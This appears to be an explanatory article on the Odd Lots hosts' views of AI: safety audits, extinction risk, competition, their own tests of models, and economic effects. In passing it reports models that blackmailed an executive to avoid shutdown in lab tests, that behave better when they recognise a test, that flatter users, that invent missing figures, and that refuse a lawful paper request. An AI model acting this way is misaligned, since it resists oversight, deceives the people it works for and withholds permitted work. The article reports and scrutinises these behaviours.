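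Painter also connected safety with debt. A company that borrows heavily to build data centers still has to meet its financial obligations if it then finds evidence that AI systems are escaping control. If it has promised lenders or landlords five years of payments, it may not survive a long pause, whereas a company that pays for computing out of profits can slow down and accept a lower return. The hosts' questions about credit therefore bear on safety here, as they seldom do in the episodes about the buildout.

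In June, both hosts looked to finance for possible remedies. When Weisenthal asked about legally requiring an outside firm to approve new models, Clark said Anthropic had recently proposed something similar, with independent tests for national-security risks and some other properties. Clark was more guarded when Alloway made a comparison with banking. He expected AI rules to borrow some ideas from bank supervision, but also wanted regulators to study what models do once they are released, since earlier tests can't reveal all their effects.

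The comparison to audits is awkward because companies pay the auditors and rating agencies that judge them, and before the 2008 crisis the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Auditors also have detailed accounting standards to apply, while Becker said the science of measuring AI was behind where it needed to be. METR had about 30 employees in April and was turning down research for lack of staff, although AI companies were willing to give it access. A law requiring outside approval would need many more qualified testers, and someone other than the AI companies to pay them.

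Two months after the Anthropic interview, the heads of leading laboratories were supporting a version of the idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). The body would have a mostly independent board and could withdraw a model's certification. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backed a similar body on August 15. The safety researcher Adam Gleave complained on the same program that when companies assess their own models, the risk always seems to come out low or medium. Independent board members would help with that only if they could also require independent tests.

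### The extinction question

Weisenthal asked Clark directly whether he saw a reasonable probability that a badly trained AI would kill every human. Clark said no, with "a big 'but.'" He said the world needs to be able to slow or pause AI development if the evidence warrants it. In laboratory tests, models had pretended to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. Weisenthal added that models can recognize a test and give answers that make them look better behaved than they are. Clark said Anthropic works to remove such behavior before releasing a model, but he would be alarmed if it became a hundred times more common with each new system.

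Weisenthal suggested that Clark did worry about an AI killing everyone in pursuit of some goal, and that part of his work was to prevent it. Clark said yes, which isn't much of a reversal, since a person can work to prevent something they consider unlikely. He said his main concern was that people would mishandle AI so badly that they lost most of its benefits, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.

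Alloway then asked whether human extinction would be a risk factor in an Anthropic IPO, and Weisenthal asked whether it was in the S-1, which was still confidential. Alloway said she understood that Clark couldn't comment. They were partly joking, but an S-1 is a reasonable place to look for a company's considered opinion, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. Disclosure would do little to reduce the danger, though. An investor who expects a company to lose a lawsuit can sell its shares or bet against them, but nobody can profit from correctly predicting extinction. Most of the people at risk would also own no shares.

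Weisenthal took the subject more seriously than the joke suggests. He said people often dismiss Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as a crank. But after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that the concern didn't seem extremely marginal. He didn't say how likely he thought such a catastrophe was.

### Whether competition leaves money for safety

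Near the end of the interview, Weisenthal asked whether anyone would still care about safety in a year, with so much money at stake. McCrory said customers need to trust an AI model, so a company can gain by making a safe one. Weisenthal asked what would happen if a rival decided to spend nothing on safety and reach artificial general intelligence first.

Whether competition leads AI companies to cut safety research depends on what customers reward. Suppose two companies each decide whether to use a fifth of their computing power for safety research. If customers always choose the most capable model, each company does better by cutting that share, whatever the other does. If customers notice and value safety, both may keep it as long as neither expects the other to cut. McCrory said there could be several stable outcomes and the problem was how to coordinate on a good one. He admitted he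 hadn't worked out the payoffs.

Clark didn't think the trade-off was that large. He said people can buy cars that are both fast and safe, and that Tesla makes a lot of money selling them. But car buyers can look up crash-test results, and regulators can order recalls. Becker had made a more limited version of the argument in April. Some safety techniques make a model better at doing what its user wants, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them, but he said this might not cover all the research that matters. A customer will notice a model that ignores instructions, but is less likely to notice one that behaves well only during tests.

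Weisenthal wasn't persuaded. After the guests had left, he asked whether customers would keep buying the car with the fastest acceleration if its maker had got there by spending less on safety research, and called this "a big question for me." He was also unsure that AI researchers would recognize alarming results. During the interview, he had said that many of them hold unusual moral views, such as concern for shrimp rights, and had asked whether the public should trust such an unrepresentative group to decide what to disclose. Clark replied that the public shouldn't have to, because the law should eventually require disclosure. Alloway pointed out that politicians would still have to act on the information, and Weisenthal said he didn't have "a ton of confidence" in the political environment.

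## Where Alloway and Weisenthal differ in enthusiasm

Near the end of the June 2026 interview, Clark asked the hosts what they expected to cover about AI in a year. Their answers, in The Transcript Desk's edited text, offer the clearest direct comparison of their interests. Weisenthal named emergent properties, meaning abilities or habits that appear in a model without anyone designing them, and whether AI will act for people in the way they expect. He also wondered whether shortages of computing power and electricity would make every other question irrelevant, and whether older companies could use AI productively.

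Alloway's answer was valuations, which she called "a basic markets-reporter answer." She also wanted to see big companies build AI into their existing systems, and wondered whether the next year would bring at least one example of it "going very, very right."

Two of Weisenthal's topics are things that could go badly wrong, and one of Alloway's is a success she would like to see, although her answer implies that she hadn't yet seen a convincing one. Calling him the enthusiast and her the skeptic would therefore be too simple.

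Enthusiasm for AI can mean enjoying the tools, expecting them to have large economic effects, or expecting the results to be good for people. A programmer might love Claude Code and still expect to lose her job to it.

There is also more evidence about Weisenthal, who gave long interviews without Alloway in February and May 2026. The evidence for Alloway's opinions comes almost entirely from remarks she made while interviewing other people, mostly in the June episode. Her November 2025 newsletter on overheating chips is about markets rather than her own attitude to the technology. Any conclusion about her enthusiasm is therefore tentative, and some of the apparent difference may be because Weisenthal talks more about himself.

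### Enjoying the tools

Weisenthal told Clark that one of his "middle-aged hobbies" was paying to run small tests on Anthropic's models. He uses the API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model, and Anthropic charges him by use.

In one test, he asked models what a website and a database were, so that he would seem to know very little. He then asked for a paper about database migration, which means moving records from one system to another. One model declined because he obviously didn't understand the subject, and offered to help him learn instead.

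Weisenthal also tested the model on schoolwork. When he asked for 1,500 words on how newspapers changed the Soviet revolution, the model wrote them. When he said he was a high school student who needed a 1,500-word paper on the impact of media by the next day, it gave him only guidelines. He asked Clark whether alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, should be with humanity or with the user. He suggested that a customer who pays $20 or $100 might just want the paper.

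For the third test, he told models he had material nonpublic information (a secret that would move a share price) and asked for an investment memo on its likely effect. Older models wrote the memo, but the newest ones refused to assist with insider trading.

Weisenthal approved of that refusal, but it made him wonder about the future. Amodei has described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center," and Weisenthal asked whether the geniuses would always want to work for humans. He thinks people should expect advanced models to respond somewhat like very sophisticated humans, and most geniuses he knows "aren't thrilled to answer dumb questions."

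The tests are better evidence that models respond to context than that they are becoming unwilling to work. A company has reasons to train its models not to help with insider trading, and a model that refuses to help with a crime may still do tedious, lawful work. A more direct test would give old and new models the same harmless but tedious task. In the schoolwork test, as Weisenthal described it, the topic and the deadline changed along with the user's identity, so any of the three could explain the different responses. Models can also answer the same request differently each time, and he didn't say how often he had repeated his requests.

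Clark said that models absorb norms from what people have written on the internet, and that developers then have to decide how much control to give the user. He thinks of a language model as more like an institution with its own rules than a tool. When he asked Claude to copy his newsletter's website into a database, it warned that this might crash the site and asked whether he had the owner's permission. He replied that he was Jack Clark, and Claude went ahead. Clark found this reasonable, though anyone could have typed the same reply.

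Weisenthal has also built software with AI. *AI #153*, an early-2026 issue of an AI newsletter, describes his project Havelock.AI as a tool that detects orality, the habits of spoken communication, in text. The idea comes from scholars such as Eric Havelock, presumably the source of the tool's name, and Walter Ong, who argued that people in cultures without writing think and speak differently because they have to remember everything. Weisenthal was pleased that the model rated both Homer and the *Real Housewives* television series as highly oral. The newsletter also quotes Mike Bird's prediction that a presidential candidate or speechwriter will use the tool, or a copy of it, in the 2028 election.

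Havelock's *Methodology* appears to describe this tool, though it doesn't name Weisenthal. The tool's developers collected many kinds of text, from epic poems to podcasts, and repeatedly asked Claude which of two texts was more oral. TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for ranking video game players, turned the wins and losses into scores from 0 to 100. Claude also labeled sentences using 68 types of marker. For example, repetition and direct address count as oral, while nested clauses and hedged claims count as literate. The developers then used the scores and labels to train smaller models to rate new text. The final score combines a judgment of the whole text with the share of its sentences that look oral.

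This method deals with one problem that *AI #153* raises, which is that chatbots asked to score a text directly tend to give answers that bunch at two extremes. Claude can decide which of two texts is more oral without knowing what a score of 50 means. The other problem the newsletter raises is that a language model may recognize a famous passage, and comparing pairs doesn't prevent that. Claude could choose Homer because it has learned that scholars consider Homer oral, and the smaller models would copy that choice. Homer is also an easy case, since the theory grew partly out of studies of the Homeric poems. A harder test would compare the tool's scores with those of human experts on unfamiliar texts.

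Weisenthal thinks other journalists should try similar projects. In May 2026, he told Hoffman that reporters would be shocked at how easily they could build a machine learning model without technical training. One such model might measure whether a politician's speeches became more favorable to cryptocurrency after a particular event. He compared the opportunity to newsrooms setting up data teams about 15 years earlier. He also said journalists would want a "sanity check" on the results. Havelock illustrates the need for one, since it is now much easier to build something that produces a score than to find out whether the score is right.

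Alloway's remarks about using AI are much briefer. In June, she said she worries about wasting energy whenever she types "please" into a prompt, which she called "also a moral concern." Clark told her not to worry. Her remark shows that she uses the tools, but it is too light to show how much she enjoys them. Later she asked Clark when "Joe" would be able to use Fable, an Anthropic model that was then unavailable while the company discussed security concerns with the US government. She may have been teasing Weisenthal, but the question suggests that she sees him as the keener user.

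### Expecting large economic effects

Weisenthal enjoys AI tools but isn't confident about their economic effects. He doubted AI's productivity gains in November 2025 and its skill with numbers in May 2026. Also in May, sounding as much like a markets reporter as Alloway does, he told Hoffman that nobody knew when, or if, the AI developers would become "remotely profitable."

When Weisenthal posts a new episode of Odd Lots, companies sometimes reply with an AI summary that took about 30 seconds to make. He admitted that these summaries were "really good," but couldn't see that they had meaningfully affected the size of the audience. He thinks most people who set aside time for a podcast want to hear a person. This is one host's impression of one show, but it illustrates how a tool can work well without changing much else.

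In June, he was more open to the idea of a large effect. He recalled that grandmasters had once tried to teach chess programs what they knew, but programs later became much stronger by playing enormous numbers of games without human examples. He thought this had significant implications for the labor market. He asked McCrory whether economists' intuitions might eventually get in the way of a model that could understand the economy better without them.

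The comparison with chess is limited because a chess game has a clear result, while an economist studying the effect of a tax can't replay the economy a billion times without it. McCrory expected models to soon have better research intuitions than his, but said they had so far improved mainly at carrying out work, such as running regressions, while people still had to choose the questions and judge the answers.

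Alloway seems impressed by the pace of progress. After the interview, she said that anyone who misses a month of AI news now feels "behind forever." Her doubts were more about the business of making the best models. She told Clark that frontier models "seem like a lot of trouble" because they take hard work and vast capital, and the government might suddenly ban a developer from selling them outside the United States. She noted a report that day that Microsoft was considering models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to cut costs, and asked whether Anthropic might move toward cheaper or open-source models, which carry less political risk.

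Clark said Anthropic already sold smaller models but had to keep working at the frontier. He put China six to 12 months behind and said losing the competition would mean losing a huge share of the future global economy. He also expected such an important technology to be "troublesome sometimes."

His answer is a better explanation of why a country might want to stay ahead than of how a company would profit from doing so. Alloway's doubts are about that profit, so AI could have large economic effects even if she is right. The same was true of her earlier uncertainty about capital spending.

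She had also asked whether AI would help big companies grow bigger or make it easier to start new ones. Clark compared AI to electricity. Existing factories made small changes such as installing light bulbs, but the factories that transformed the economy were new ones built around electric power. Large companies have more data, he said, but young ones can move faster because they have less bureaucracy.

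Weisenthal mentioned this comparison in his answer about the coming year, and Alloway returned to the point about bureaucracy in hers. The success story she wants would show that one large company can overcome bureaucracy, but not how many others would.

### Expecting good outcomes

Weisenthal is most hopeful about his own profession. He told Hoffman that a steady or growing number of people would want to hear from other people, and that listening to a human might become "somewhat of a luxury." He thought the brokerage Charles Schwab's plan to serve less wealthy customers with AI might give more people services that had been too expensive to offer them, but might also mean that only the rich got to talk to a person.

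Weisenthal said that many criticisms of AI sound like descriptions of the past 15 or 20 years, when social media and the technology industry damaged attention spans, polarized politics and widened inequality. He was open to AI surprising people instead of continuing those trends. His point is a reason not to assume the worst, but AI could still make these problems worse. When Hoffman pointed out how much of Anthropic's growth in value had gone to private investors, Weisenthal agreed that AI seemed to be "turbocharging" inequality. He added that some of today's AI billionaires might not stay billionaires, and that he was trying not to be too rigid in his expectations.

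Chatbots' flattery troubles him more than their invented facts. In February 2026, he told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Obscure Media Theory That Explains '99% of Everything'*, that he could type something stupid into a chatbot and it would praise the idea and offer to explore it further. He complained that chatbots "do not correct you." In May, he said that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, matter less than many people think, and that flattery is a much worse problem. He mentioned users who come to believe they are close to a great discovery in mathematics or physics, and expected AI to create new mental health problems of this kind.

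A good argument for his ranking is that readers can check an invented fact against another source, but flattery makes them less inclined to check anything. The argument is less convincing for data work, where one invented number can spoil an analysis. McCrory gave the hosts an example in June, when he described Claude filling in missing economic figures from memory.

The model that refused to write the database paper in Weisenthal's tests also told him that he didn't understand the subject, which complicates his complaint that chatbots never correct anyone. In February he objected to models that please users too readily, and in June he asked whether models should refuse paying users. Both concerns are about whose interests a model should serve, and always doing what the user wants would make the flattery worse.

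Weisenthal hadn't decided how AI fits his theory that communication is becoming more oral. A chatbot is conversational, but unlike social media users, it doesn't insult people or try to outdo them. Thompson suggested that talking to one felt more like private thought, so AI might bring back some of the habits of reading. Weisenthal called this "very plausible," since a person can close the computer and not worry that an argument is continuing without them. But he also expected faked records to make it harder to establish what had happened.

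Hoffman's headline says that Weisenthal "is not an AI doomer." That fits what he said in May about jobs and the media, but a few weeks later he pressed Clark harder about extinction than Alloway did. Enjoying the tools may even add to his worry, since models sometimes declined to do what he asked in his experiments.

Alloway didn't predict whether AI would turn out well overall, but she said one has to hope that policymakers "pick up the ball" on its social and labor-market effects. She was more receptive than Weisenthal to Clark's argument that safety can help sell a model, especially against cheaper, more open rivals, and said, "You can see the appeal."
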